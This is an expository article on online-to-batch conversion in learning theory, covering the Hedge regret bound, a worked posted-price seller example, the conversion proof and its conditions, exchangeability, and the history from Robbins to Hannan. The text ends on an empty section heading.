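# From Online-Learning Guarantees to One-Shot Guarantees: Online-to-Batch Conversion for I.I.D. Instances

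## What do online and one-shot guarantees promise?

Online-to-batch conversion is a technique in learning theory, the mathematical study of how well an algorithm can predict from past data. It turns a method for making a long series of decisions, with a guarantee on its average performance, into a single predictor with a guarantee for one new case. The conversion assumes that all the cases come independently from one fixed distribution, an assumption the original method doesn't need.

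The two guarantees come from different theories, which the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi compares in his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). In the statistical theory, a learner trains on a whole batch of data and is then tested on separate data, and all the data are drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. In online learning, the learner is tested on each new data point and then trains on it. The data need not be random, and an adversary may even choose each point to do the most damage. This worst-case approach goes back to work such as *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, which makes no assumption about how the sequence arises.

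### The online protocol and regret

Online learning runs in rounds, numbered $t = 1, \dots, T$. Each round has the same four steps:

1. The learner fixes a predictor $h_t$, a rule for what to do in this round.
2. An instance $z_t$ arrives.
3. The learner suffers a loss $\ell(h_t, z_t)$, a number between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible).
4. The learner sees the instance in full, works out what any other predictor would have lost on it, and chooses $h_{t+1}$ accordingly.

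An instance is whatever one round presents. The survey *Online Learning* (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018) uses a spam filter as a running example. There, an instance is an email together with its true label, a predictor is a filter, and the loss could be 1 for a misfiled email and 0 otherwise. In the survey's version, the email arrives first and the learner then classifies it. In Zhang's lecture notes *Online to batch conversion* (2019), the learner commits to a whole filter before seeing the email. The two versions are equivalent because a filter specifies a response to every possible email. The conversion relies on the fact that $h_t$ can depend on the earlier instances $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$ but never on $z_t$, which is easier to see in Zhang's version.

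How should one score such a learner? Total loss alone won't do. If an adversary labels emails by flipping a coin, every filter misfiles about half of them, and that is no fault of the learner's. So the theory measures the learner against a comparison class $\mathcal H$, a set of fixed predictors chosen in advance. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best member of that class, picked with hindsight:

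$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(h_t, z_t) \;-\; \min_{h \in \mathcal H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(h, z_t).$$

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, describe the set-up as a game between a learner and nature, with regret as the score. Regret is usually positive, but it can be negative because the learner may switch predictors while the benchmark must use one throughout. The aim is to make regret grow more slowly than $T$. Then the average regret $\mathrm{Reg}_T / T$ shrinks towards zero (or below), and in the long run the learner does about as well per round as the best fixed predictor. The learner may still do badly if every fixed predictor is bad.

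### The Hedge bound

With finitely many candidates, a simple method called Hedge, or exponential weights, achieves this. Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced it in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapting an earlier weighting rule of Littlestone and Warmuth to the problem of dividing resources among options. Each of the $K$ candidates starts with the same weight. In each round, the learner picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies every candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a positive constant. The weight of a candidate with high losses therefore shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

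For losses in $[0,1]$ and a well-chosen $\eta$, Hedge satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}}$$

on any sequence of instances whatever. The expectation is over the learner's own random picks. It involves no randomness in the data, because the theory assumes none. The bound grows like $\sqrt T$, so the average regret falls like $1/\sqrt T$. It grows very slowly with the number of candidates: going from 100 to 10,000 of them raises it by about 41%.

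Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that this bound, which they credit to earlier work by Cesa-Bianchi and coauthors, cannot be improved for Hedge. For an even number of candidates, they built a sequence on which Hedge incurs that much regret as $T$ grows. For most of the run, the two halves of the candidate pool take turns being right, so in every second round Hedge favours the half that has just won and is about to lose. This adds about $\eta T/8$ to the regret in total. A single candidate then wins every remaining round, which adds about $(\ln K)/\eta$ before Hedge's weights catch up. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the first amount and increases the second. Their sum is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$, where it equals the bound above.

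### A seller with many buyers

For example, a seller offers one item to each buyer in a sequence. Buyer $t$ has a value $v_t$ between 0 and 1, which is the most they would pay. The seller posts a price $p_t$, and the buyer buys the item if and only if $v_t \ge p_t$. Afterwards the seller learns $v_t$. Here the instance is a buyer and the predictor is a price. The loss is 1 minus the revenue, so regret is the revenue the best fixed price would have earned minus the revenue the seller earned.

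The revealed value lets the seller compute what every other price would have earned from the same buyer, which Hedge requires. *Multi-scale Online Learning and its Applications to Online Auctions* (2017) describes a realistic setting for this, in which buyers submit bids and a buyer gets the item if the bid exceeds a hidden price. A seller in an ordinary shop learns less. In the model of *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), the seller observes only whether a sale took place, so a refusal at 0.60 does not show whether the buyer would have accepted 0.50. This problem is harder, and the Hedge bound does not apply to it directly.

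Suppose the seller restricts herself to the 100 prices 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1.00. Rounding any price down to this grid keeps every buyer who would have bought and loses at most 0.01 in revenue on each. With $K = 100$ and $T = 10{,}000$ buyers, the Hedge bound is about 152, or 0.0152 per buyer. With only 100 buyers, the bound per buyer is ten times larger, at 0.152.

Suppose exactly half of the 10,000 buyers have value 0.40 and the other half 0.90. A fixed price of 0.40 sells to everyone and earns 4,000, while a fixed price of 0.90 sells to half and earns 4,500, the most any fixed price can earn. Hedge therefore earns at least about 4,348 in expectation, whatever order the buyers arrive in and without being given the two values beforehand.

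### The one sale that counts

Now let the 10,000 sales be practice. The seller has one more item, and this time the sale matters: one price, one buyer, no second attempt. This is the one-shot problem, and it belongs to the statistical theory. There is a fixed distribution $D$ over instances. The learner gets $T$ independent draws from it as training data and must output a single predictor $\hat h$ to face a fresh draw. The yardstick is the risk of a predictor, its expected loss on that fresh instance:

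$$L(h) = \mathbb E_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(h, z)].$$

Like regret, excess risk measures the gap to the best member of the comparison class. The excess risk of $\hat h$ is $L(\hat h) - \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L(h)$. If a new buyer is equally likely to have value 0.40 or 0.90, the price 0.90 earns 0.45 on average and has the lowest risk, 0.55. The price 0.40 has an excess risk of 0.05. A price of 0.65 is worse than either, with an excess risk of 0.125, because it loses the buyers with value 0.40 without charging the others more than 0.65. A seller who knew $D$ could calculate the best price without any practice, but in the one-shot problem she doesn't know $D$.

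Definitions of excess risk vary slightly. Hoi and colleagues measure it from the best predictor of any kind and split it into estimation error, which comes from having limited data, and approximation error, which comes from the comparison class being too narrow. Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, measure it from the best member of the class, as above, so only the estimation error remains. Regret is the online counterpart of estimation error only. For example, a seller whose grid contained only prices above 0.95 could have zero regret, and zero excess risk under this second definition, while selling nothing.

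### In expectation, or with high probability

Risk averages over the fresh buyer, but the training data are random too. A different set of 10,000 practice buyers would have led the seller to a different price, with a different risk. So the excess risk of $\hat h$ is also random, and there are two common ways to bound it. A bound in expectation limits its average over the random draw of the training set. A high-probability bound gives a level that the excess risk exceeds with probability at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number chosen in advance.

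Guarantees in expectation and guarantees with high probability can rank methods differently. Suppose one pricing method always chooses 0.88, which has an excess risk of 0.01. A second method chooses 0.90, which has no excess risk, in 98% of practice runs, but in the other 2% it chooses 1.00, a price that nobody pays, with an excess risk of 0.45. The second method is better in expectation (0.009 against 0.01). But the smallest bound on excess risk that holds with 99% probability is 0.45 for the second method and 0.01 for the first. A seller with one practice run and one sale might reasonably prefer the first.

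An expectation bound also implies a weaker bound on single runs if the learner is proper, meaning that it outputs only members of the comparison class. Its excess risk then cannot be negative, so Markov's inequality turns an expected excess risk of $\varepsilon$ into a bound of $\varepsilon/\delta$ that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. At 99% confidence, this bound is $100\varepsilon$. Good high-probability bounds grow only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, which is about 4.6 in this case, but they need a separate proof, and for some methods no such bound holds. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, point to versions of the one-inclusion graph algorithm, a classification method, that are optimal in expectation but perform poorly by the high-probability standard.

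### What the seller knows before the last sale

After 10,000 buyers, the online guarantee applies to money the seller has already earned. It would hold even if the buyers had conspired against her, but it limits only her total shortfall. A shortfall of 152 could mean that she lost 0.015 on every buyer, or that she lost 0.90 on each of about 168 buyers and nothing on the rest. If only one sale in the run counted, the bound could not rule out that it was one of those 168.

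The online guarantee is even weaker for the sale, which comes after the run. The guarantee allows any sequence of buyers, so the next buyer can have any value. For example, a buyer with value 0.05 could follow ten thousand buyers with value 0.90. Hedge would almost certainly miss that last sale, yet its regret bound for 10,001 rounds would still hold. It is also unclear which price to post, because Hedge produces a different set of weights in every round and the guarantee covers the whole sequence of picks, not any single pick.

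The i.i.d. assumption supplies the missing link between the last buyer and the earlier ones. If all 10,001 buyers are independent draws from the same distribution, the seller can choose one of her 10,000 past rounds at random and post the price she used in it. Her expected excess risk, measured against the best price on the grid, is then at most the bound on average regret, 0.0152. This is the simplest form of online-to-batch conversion. The bound holds in expectation, but the sale will happen only once, and even the best price, 0.90, fails to sell half of the time.

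### Origins

Online-to-batch conversion was in use before it had that name. The Perceptron, an early online algorithm for separating two classes of points with a line or plane, makes a limited number of mistakes on a sequence of any length if a wide enough gap separates the classes. In a 1974 book, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this mistake bound to bound the Perceptron's expected risk on i.i.d. data. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), their argument, which swaps the roles of training and test examples, is probably a decade older than the book. Aden-Ali and colleagues trace early uses of the conversion to the 1974 book and to a 1965 paper by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer. In *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, Littlestone (1989) analysed a general method that runs an online algorithm, keeps all its hypotheses, and chooses among them with a further round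 of testing. Helmbold and Warmuth's *On Weak Learning* (a 1992 report, published as a journal article in 1995) converted a bound on total mistakes into a small probability of a mistake on the last trial. Bounds of that kind hold in expectation. In a 2001 conference paper, *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile proved high-probability bounds for arbitrary online algorithms with bounded losses, without setting aside any data for testing. Zhang's notes cite the journal version, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), for the conversion theorem.

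## Why does an average over i.i.d. rounds bound the loss of a single round?

The seller can use the price from a random practice round for the last sale. The proof is a few lines long and relies mostly on timing. She chose each practice price before she met the buyer it was for, so the price is independent of that buyer, just as it is independent of the last buyer.

### The theorem and its proof

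Let $z_1, \dots, z_T$ be independent draws from $D$, and let an online learner run on them with predictors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. Pick a round $I$ uniformly at random from $1$ to $T$, ignoring everything that happened in the run. Then

$$\mathbb E[L(h_I)] - \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L(h) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]}{T}.$$

The expectations average over the training instances, the learner's own random choices and the pick of $I$. The proof below largely follows Zhang.

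Start with a single round. Once the learner has fixed $h_t$, the only thing still uncertain about its loss is $z_t$, which is a fresh draw from $D$ whatever happened earlier. The expected loss, given the past, is therefore the risk of $h_t$:

$$\mathbb E[\ell(h_t, z_t) \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, h_t] = L(h_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[\ell(h_t, z_t)] = \mathbb E[L(h_t)].$$

Suppose the first 499 buyers have led the seller to post 0.90 in round 500. If buyer 500 is equally likely to have value 0.40 or 0.90, the seller's loss will be either 1 or 0.10. Her expected loss is therefore 0.55, which is the risk of the price 0.90. After any other history, her expected loss likewise equals the risk of the price she posts. This remains true when Hedge picks the price at random, provided that the learner's internal randomness is independent of the data, as Orabona requires.

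Next comes the benchmark. Let $h^*$ be the predictor of lowest risk. The best total in hindsight is never higher than the total of $h^*$, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{h \in \mathcal H} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(h, z_t)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(h^*, z_t)\Big] = T \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L(h).$$

This is the only inequality in the proof, and it can be strict. Take 100 flips of a fair coin, with "always heads" and "always tails" as the comparison class. Every learner makes 50 mistakes in expectation, as do both of these predictors. The better of the two in hindsight makes only about 46 in expectation, because one side usually comes up more often, so every learner has an expected regret of about 4. The theorem then bounds the excess risk by 0.04, although the true excess risk is zero.

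The last step is the random round. Since $I$ is equally likely to be any round, the expected risk of $h_I$ is the average of the expected risks. Putting everything together,

$$\mathbb E[L(h_I)] = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb E[L(h_t)] = \frac1T\, \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(h_t, z_t)\Big] \le \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L(h) + \frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]}{T},$$

where the inequality uses the definition of regret and the bound on the benchmark.

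Kakade, in *Online to Batch Conversions*, arranges the proof differently, in a way that makes the role of luck visible. For each round, define

$$Z_t = \big[\ell(h_t, z_t) - L(h_t)\big] - \big[\ell(h^*, z_t) - L(h^*)\big].$$

This is the bad luck of the learner's predictor in round $t$, minus the bad luck of $h^*$ on the same instance. Rearranging and summing gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big[L(h_t) - L(h^*)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_T - \sum_{t=1}^T Z_t,$$

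which holds in every single run. Each $Z_t$ has mean zero given the past, so the luck disappears in expectation and the theorem follows. It doesn't disappear in any particular run.

The argument uses only the fact that regret is a sum over rounds, so it applies to other sums too. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) states the conversion for any finite collection of functions of the context, the forecast and the outcome. If an online method keeps the sum of each function over $n$ rounds within $R(n)$ of zero, then a forecaster from a random round keeps each function's expected value within $R(n)/n$ of zero on a fresh case. For example, one function could equal the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus 0.7 on days with a 70% forecast of rain, and zero on all other days. If the online method keeps this function's sum small, the forecaster's 70% forecasts will be roughly right on new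 days.

### Counting mistakes

The argument is even simpler for classifiers. If an online learner makes at most $M$ mistakes in $T$ i.i.d. rounds, the classifier from a randomly chosen round has expected error at most $M/T$. This bound needs no comparison class, so the inequality about hindsight is unnecessary. *Batch learning via online prediction* (Hsu, 2017) therefore states that the expected error equals the expected number of mistakes divided by $T$.

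Hsu also uses one fewer example. A run on $n$ training examples produces $n+1$ classifiers, the initial one and one after each example. If the learner picks among all $n+1$, the expected error is $\mathbb E[M_{n+1}]/(n+1)$, where $M_{n+1}$ counts the mistakes on $n+1$ i.i.d. examples. The seller likewise needs only 9,999 practice buyers, because her price for round 10,000 depends only on the earlier buyers.

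Suppose the gap between two classes of email is wide enough that the Perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes on any sequence. After 999 training emails, a classifier from a random round misfiles a new email with probability at most 25/1,000, or 2.5%. After 9,999 emails, the bound is 0.25%. This bound falls like $1/T$, faster than Hedge's $1/\sqrt T$, because the cap on mistakes doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

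### The numbers for the seller

Hedge's regret over 10,000 buyers is at most about 152, so by the theorem, the price from a random round has an expected excess risk of at most 152/10,000 = 0.0152. If the buyers' values are 0.40 and 0.90 with equal probability, the best price earns 0.45 on average, so her price earns at least 0.4348 on average.

The bound applies to the average over rounds, and the excess risk in a single round can be much larger. In round 1, Hedge has no data and picks uniformly from the 100 prices, which earns about 0.246 in expectation. Its excess risk is 0.204, more than thirteen times the bound. This is acceptable to the seller because she has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking round 1, and later rounds are better.

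So far the benchmark is the best price on the grid. Rounding a price down to the grid loses at most 0.01, so the bound on the seller's expected shortfall against the best price between 0 and 1 is 0.0252. Huh and Kandasamy (2025) use the same rounding for a richer set of pricing rules in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*. The price is rounded down because rounding 0.895 up to 0.90, for example, could lose every buyer whose value is 0.895.

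This grid is too coarse for 10,000 buyers. With 1,000 prices, the regret bound rises only to about 186, or 0.0186 per buyer, while the rounding loss drops to 0.001, for a total of 0.0196. A grid of 10,000 prices is slightly worse, at about 0.0216, because the extra prices raise the regret bound by more than they reduce the rounding loss.

In Huh and Kandasamy's own problem, the price depends on features of the buyer or the good. Before she sees the features, the seller commits to a policy that maps them to prices. When the data are i.i.d., Huh and Kandasamy also return the policy from a random round, and its expected revenue falls short of the best policy's by at most the average regret.

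They also use the timing argument to show what an efficient seller cannot do. They construct i.i.d. pricing problems in which it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy earns more than a certain threshold or every policy earns less than a slightly lower one. If a good policy exists, a low-regret seller's average revenue comes close to what that policy earns. If none exists, her expected average revenue stays below the lower threshold, because she fixes each policy before its buyer arrives and so can't profit from that buyer's particular value. We could therefore use her average revenue to tell which case holds. So no polynomial-time seller restricted to these policies can guarantee regret of at most $T^c$ times a polynomial in the problem size, for a fixed $c < 1$, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The seller with 100 prices avoids this limit because she can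 list all her candidates.

### What the guarantee requires

The seller's guarantee depends on six conditions:

1. The learner fixes each predictor before its instance arrives.
2. Each training instance is independent of the earlier ones.
3. The final instance is a fresh draw from the same distribution.
4. The choice of round ignores the losses.
5. Feedback arrives during the run.
6. The learner's actions don't alter later instances.

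The learner needs feedback to make its regret small, and the other conditions are needed to carry a small regret over to the final instance. The examples below break these conditions one at a time. Most use the same seller, with values of 0.40 and 0.90 in equal proportion.

If the seller could see each buyer's value before posting a price, she would post that value and earn 0.65 per buyer on average. The best fixed price earns 0.45, so her regret would be about −2,000 and the theorem would give an excess risk of at most −0.20. That is impossible because no price on the grid earns more than the best fixed price. A price from a random round of this run is 0.40 or 0.90 with equal probability and earns 0.425 on average from a new buyer.

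Training on the same data several times causes the same problem less visibly. Suppose a fair coin decides the label of every email, and a learner memorises each label it sees. It misfiles half of the emails on its first pass and none on its second. Its average loss over both passes is 1/4, yet each of its predictors misfiles half of all new emails. The average is too low because, on the second pass, each predictor already depends on the email it is about to classify. Hsu gives the same reason why a classifier's training error is a biased estimate of its true error.

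Drawing each round's instance at random, with replacement, from a stored training set makes the rounds i.i.d. again, but from a different distribution. Orabona points out that minimising the average loss on a training set is a different problem from minimising the risk. The theorem now bounds the loss on a random member of the training set, which the memorising learner can reduce to zero while its risk stays at 1/2.

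The bound can fail when buyers are identically distributed but not independent. Suppose the first buyer's value is 0.40 or 0.90 with equal probability, and the next 9,999 buyers all have the same value as the first. A seller who always posts the last value she saw loses at most 0.90 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so her average regret is below 0.0001. But half of the time she ends up posting 0.40, which has an excess risk of 0.05 against an independent new buyer from the same distribution. Her expected excess risk is therefore about 0.025, hundreds of times the supposed bound.

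A change of distribution at the end can do more damage. If the practice buyers are as before but the last buyer comes from a group whose members all have value 0.40, the price 0.90 earns nothing, while a price of 0.40 would have earned 0.40. Under milder kinds of dependence and drift, part of the guarantee still holds.

The seller can do badly by choosing the price from the round with the most revenue. Suppose now that one buyer in ten has value 1.00 and the rest have value 0.40. The best price is 0.40, which always sells. Hedge also tries higher prices in many of its early rounds, and a few of these rounds happen to have a buyer with value 1.00. The round with the most revenue is almost certainly one of these, so the seller posts a price above 0.40. Such a price earns at most 0.10 in expectation, so its excess risk is at least 0.30.

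*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) proves that using the observed losses to choose among predictors can't, in general, be relied on to help. Suppose there are two rounds, and the second predictor may depend on the first outcome. Any rule that uses the observed outcomes to depart from an even pick, which selects each predictor with equal probability, does worse than an even pick in some environment. For example, let the first predictor succeed with probability 0.7. If it succeeds, the learner's second predictor is equally good. If it fails, the learner switches to one that succeeds with probability 0.4. A rule that keeps whichever predictor did better, and flips a coin after a tie, will keep the worse predictor whenever the first fails and the second succeeds. This happens 12% of the time and lowers the chance of success by 0.15 each time, so the rule's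 overall chance of success is 0.018 lower than an even pick's. No other case offsets this, because the two predictors are equally good after a first success. The paper avoids the problem by scoring predictors from the first half of a run on instances from the second half.

Without feedback, the conversion still holds but gives no useful guarantee. Hedge would leave all its weights equal and keep posting random prices, with a regret of about 2,040 after 10,000 buyers. If the seller learned all the values at the end, she could still analyse them, but that would be ordinary batch learning.

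Partial feedback is harder to handle, because whether the learner sees a data point may depend on what that data point contains. Suppose a company buys medical records to train a disease classifier. Half of the patients have the disease and want 0.80 for their record; the others want 0.20. A fixed offer of 0.50 buys only the records of healthy patients. A classifier that labels everyone healthy then makes no errors on the purchased records, but it is wrong about half of all patients. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with importance weighting. The learner randomises its offers and divides each loss it observes by the probability of having bought that record. A record with a one in ten chance of purchase thus counts ten times when bought, and the estimated losses are right on average. With an expected budget $B$ and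 convex losses, the regret is at most of order $T/\sqrt B$, and the standard conversion turns this into an expected excess risk of order $1/\sqrt B$. The average regret therefore tends to zero as $B$ grows, even if the learner sees a shrinking fraction of the data.

Finally, buyers may react to the seller. Huh and Kandasamy give the example of a bakery that buys milk every day and bids below its true value for a while to get the producer to lower the price. Suppose the milk is worth 0.90 to the bakery, but it always bids 0.10. Against these bids, the best fixed price is 0.10, and a producer who learns to charge 0.10 has almost no regret. A one-time buyer with the same value has no future price to influence and would pay 0.90, so the producer's price has an excess risk of 0.80. To prevent this, Huh and Kandasamy learn only from a secret random selection of rounds, which limits how much any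 bid can affect later prices, and occasionally post a random price, which makes a dishonest bid immediately costly.

### Exchangeable instances and leave-one-out error

Independence is more than the proof needs. Let $z$ be the final instance and suppose only that $z_1, \dots, z_T, z$ are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The learner computes $h_t$ from $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$ and perhaps some independent random bits. Now swap $z_t$ with $z$. The swap leaves $h_t$ untouched, because neither instance went into it, and by exchangeability

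$$(z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, z_t) \quad\text{and}\quad (z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}, z)$$

have the same distribution. Hence $\mathbb E[\ell(h_t, z_t)] = \mathbb E[\ell(h_t, z)]$. Hsu's proof of the mistake-bound version uses this very swap, though for i.i.d. examples.

The rest of the proof also goes through. Every training instance has the same distribution as $z$, so a fixed predictor's expected total loss is $T$ times its expected loss on $z$. The result is

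$$\mathbb E[\ell(h_I, z)] \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal H} \mathbb E[\ell(h, z)] + \frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]}{T}.$$

This also covers a seller who faces no instance distribution in the usual sense. Suppose an adversary chooses the values of 10,001 buyers, who then arrive in random order. Their values aren't independent. For example, if the pool contains 5,000 buyers with value 0.90 and the seller has already met them all, no more are coming. But the values are exchangeable, so her expected shortfall on the last buyer is still at most 0.0152, measured against the fixed price that does best on average over the whole pool.

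Exchangeability also explains why the guarantee fails for the copied buyers. The 10,000 copies are exchangeable among themselves, but adding an independent buyer at the end makes the whole sequence no longer exchangeable. If the last buyer were another copy instead, the guarantee would hold, and the seller would be right to post the last value she saw.

The same swap connects online learning with leave-one-out error, a standard estimate of how well a method predicts. To compute this error on $t$ examples, one sets aside each example in turn, trains on the other $t-1$, tests on the one set aside, and averages the $t$ losses. Under exchangeability, the expected loss is the same whichever example is set aside, so we can consider only the case where it is the last. Training on the first $t-1$ examples and testing on the last is what an online learner does in round $t$. Its expected loss in that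 round is therefore the expected leave-one-out error of the same method on $t$ examples, and its expected total loss is the sum of these errors for every sample size from 1 to $T$. Choosing a round at random means choosing the amount of training data at random, from 0 to $T-1$ examples.

Leave-one-out reasoning can also give guarantees for some learners that make several passes over the data. An early example is Vapnik and Chervonenkis's argument for the Perceptron, which changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. Suppose the Perceptron cycles through $n+1$ examples until it classifies all of them correctly, making at most $M$ mistakes over all passes. If we remove an example on which it never made a mistake, the run is otherwise unchanged, so the final classifier is the same and still classifies that example correctly. Leave-one-out testing can therefore fail on at most $M$ of the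 $n+1$ examples, and the expected error of a Perceptron trained to completion on $n$ examples is at most $M/(n+1)$. With 999 emails and at most 25 mistakes, this is again 2.5%, but the bound now applies to the final classifier, without picking a random round. The argument doesn't help with the memorising learner, because that learner changes with every example it sees.

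## In what sense are the instances draws from a prior?

A Bayesian who faces a single uncertain decision starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the situations that might come up. The instance distribution $D$ in the conversion theorem is a prior in this sense, and the practice rounds are draws from it. Calling $D$ a prior does not imply that the learner knows it, and statisticians also use the word for other things.

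### Known, unknown and uncertain distributions

If the seller knows the distribution of buyers' values and can sample from it on a computer, she doesn't need real buyers for practice. She can simulate as many as she likes, run Hedge on them and post the price from a random round. With 100 prices, about 2.3 million simulated buyers bring the bound on her excess risk down to 0.001. She could calculate the best price directly for a problem this small, but simulation also works when there are too many possible instances to list.

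Simulation requires her to compute the losses, which is easy here because every simulated buyer comes with a value. But a doctor who can sample diseases at their true frequencies can't practise on simulated patients unless she also knows how well each treatment works against each disease. If the simulated distribution is wrong, running more simulations doesn't correct it.

In the standard case, the distribution is fixed but unknown, and the 10,000 practice buyers are real. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) contrasts this case with classical decision theory, which assumes a known source. It also treats the case where no source exists and the data are arbitrary, which is the setting of the Hedge bound. The seller runs the same algorithm whether or not a source exists, because $D$ is used in the conversion proof but not in Hedge.

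The seller may also have beliefs about the distribution itself. Say she thinks the share of buyers with value 0.90 is either 20% or 60%, with equal probability, and that all the others have value 0.40. From her point of view the buyers are no longer independent, since a run of high values makes the 60% share more likely. They are still exchangeable, because their order carries no information. (By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure: chance first picks a distribution, then draws independently from it.)

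The conversion proof applies separately to each possible share, because the buyers are i.i.d. given the share. The seller's expected excess risk is therefore at most 0.0152 in either case. If the share is 20%, the best price is 0.40, which earns 0.40. If it is 60%, the best price is 0.90, which earns 0.54 on average. Averaged over her belief, she earns at least 0.47 − 0.0152, or about 0.455. A seller with the same belief but no practice would earn at most 0.40 on average, by posting 0.40. The guarantee is stronger than the one from the exchangeable version of the theorem, because that version compares her only with the single price that does best on average over both possibilities. The algorithm doesn't use her belief, so a wrong belief does no harm.

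The starting weights of Hedge, which many authors call a prior, are something else again. They are weights on prices, and they say nothing about how often buyers of each kind turn up. If the seller gives the price 0.90 a starting weight of $w$, her expected regret against that price is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

With 10,000 buyers and the learning rate used so far (about 0.061), equal starting weights on 100 prices give the earlier bound of 152. The bound is about 87 for a price with a starting weight of one half, and about 303 for a price with a starting weight of one in a million. Poorly chosen starting weights make the bound larger but leave it valid, whereas a wrong instance distribution can invalidate it.

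### Robbins and the thousand patients

The link between long runs of decisions and priors is older than the modern theory of online learning. In 1950 the statistician Herbert Robbins presented a problem with no prior and showed that a good solution behaves as if there were one. *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods* (Cun-Hui Zhang, 2003) recounts the example that Robbins published in 1951.

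Suppose a clinic has test readings for 1,000 patients. Patient $i$ has a true state $\theta_i$, which is +1 if they are ill and −1 if they are healthy, and their reading $X_i$ is $\theta_i$ plus normal noise with variance 1. The clinic must call each patient ill or healthy and wants to make as few wrong calls as possible. The obvious rule is to call a patient ill when the reading is positive. This rule gets 15.9% of calls wrong on average, however many patients are ill.

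Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are ill. Somebody who knew this number, but not which patients they were, could do much better. A reading of $x$ is $e^{2x}$ times as likely from an ill patient as from a healthy one. If a share $p$ of the patients is ill, the odds that this patient is ill are therefore $\frac{p}{1-p}e^{2x}$, and these exceed 1 when

$$x > \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, the threshold is about −1.10. The clinic then misses about 16 of the 900 ill patients and wrongly diagnoses about 54 of the 100 healthy ones. That makes 70 errors, compared with 159 for the obvious rule.

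The clinic doesn't know $p$, but it can estimate it as $(1 + \text{the average reading})/2$, because the average reading is close to the average state, $2p - 1$. With 1,000 patients, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Even if the estimate is 0.87 or 0.93, almost two standard deviations off, the resulting threshold gets only about 7.1% of calls wrong, against 7.0% for the ideal threshold. If exactly half of the patients are ill, the ideal threshold is 0, so estimating $p$ doesn't help the clinic, but it does very little harm.

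Together, the readings show how many patients are ill, and that number is relevant to every diagnosis, even though one patient's reading carries no information about another patient's state.

Nobody drew the patients' states at random, but 7.0% is still the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that any rule can achieve, for a single patient under a prior that makes illness 90% likely. If we apply one fixed threshold to every patient, the average error over the 1,000 patients equals the expected error on one patient picked at random from the list, who is ill with probability 0.9. The empirical distribution of the true states, which records how often each state occurs, therefore serves as a prior. The random pick has the same role as the random round in online-to-batch conversion. Robbins proved that a rule using all the readings comes arbitrarily close to this Bayes risk as the number of patients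 grows, uniformly over all possible lists of states.

Unlike the seller, the clinic never finds out whether it was right. It can do without this feedback only because it knows the distribution of the noise.

### Hannan and repeated play

Robbins's clinic has every reading before it makes its first decision. His student James Hannan wanted to pool information across decisions made one after another. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalled that Robbins considered this version harder because only the first part of the data is available at each stage.

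Hannan's solution, published in 1957, concerns a player who meets the same opponent in the same game many times. The natural strategy of playing the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves can fail badly. Suppose the game is to guess whether the opponent will show heads or tails. An opponent who can work out the guess in advance shows the other side, and the player loses every round, although one of the two fixed guesses would have been right at least half the time. Hannan therefore smoothed the best response by adding random noise to the past frequencies, so that the opponent can no longer predict it exactly.

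He measured performance by what he called modified regret, which is the player's average loss minus the Bayes risk under the empirical distribution of the opponent's moves. This Bayes risk is also Robbins's benchmark. Modified regret equals average regret because a fixed action's average loss depends only on how often the opponent made each move, so the lowest possible loss against those frequencies is the loss of the best fixed action in hindsight. Gilliland, in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, reports that when the opponent has finitely many moves, Hannan's strategies reduce modified regret at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ over $n$ rounds, whatever the opponent does. Hedge has the same rate.

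Few people noticed Hannan's result, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi partly attribute to his cryptic writing and notation. Computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered it only in the 1990s. A strategy whose average regret is at most zero in the long run is now called Hannan consistent.

### Fixed or random parameters

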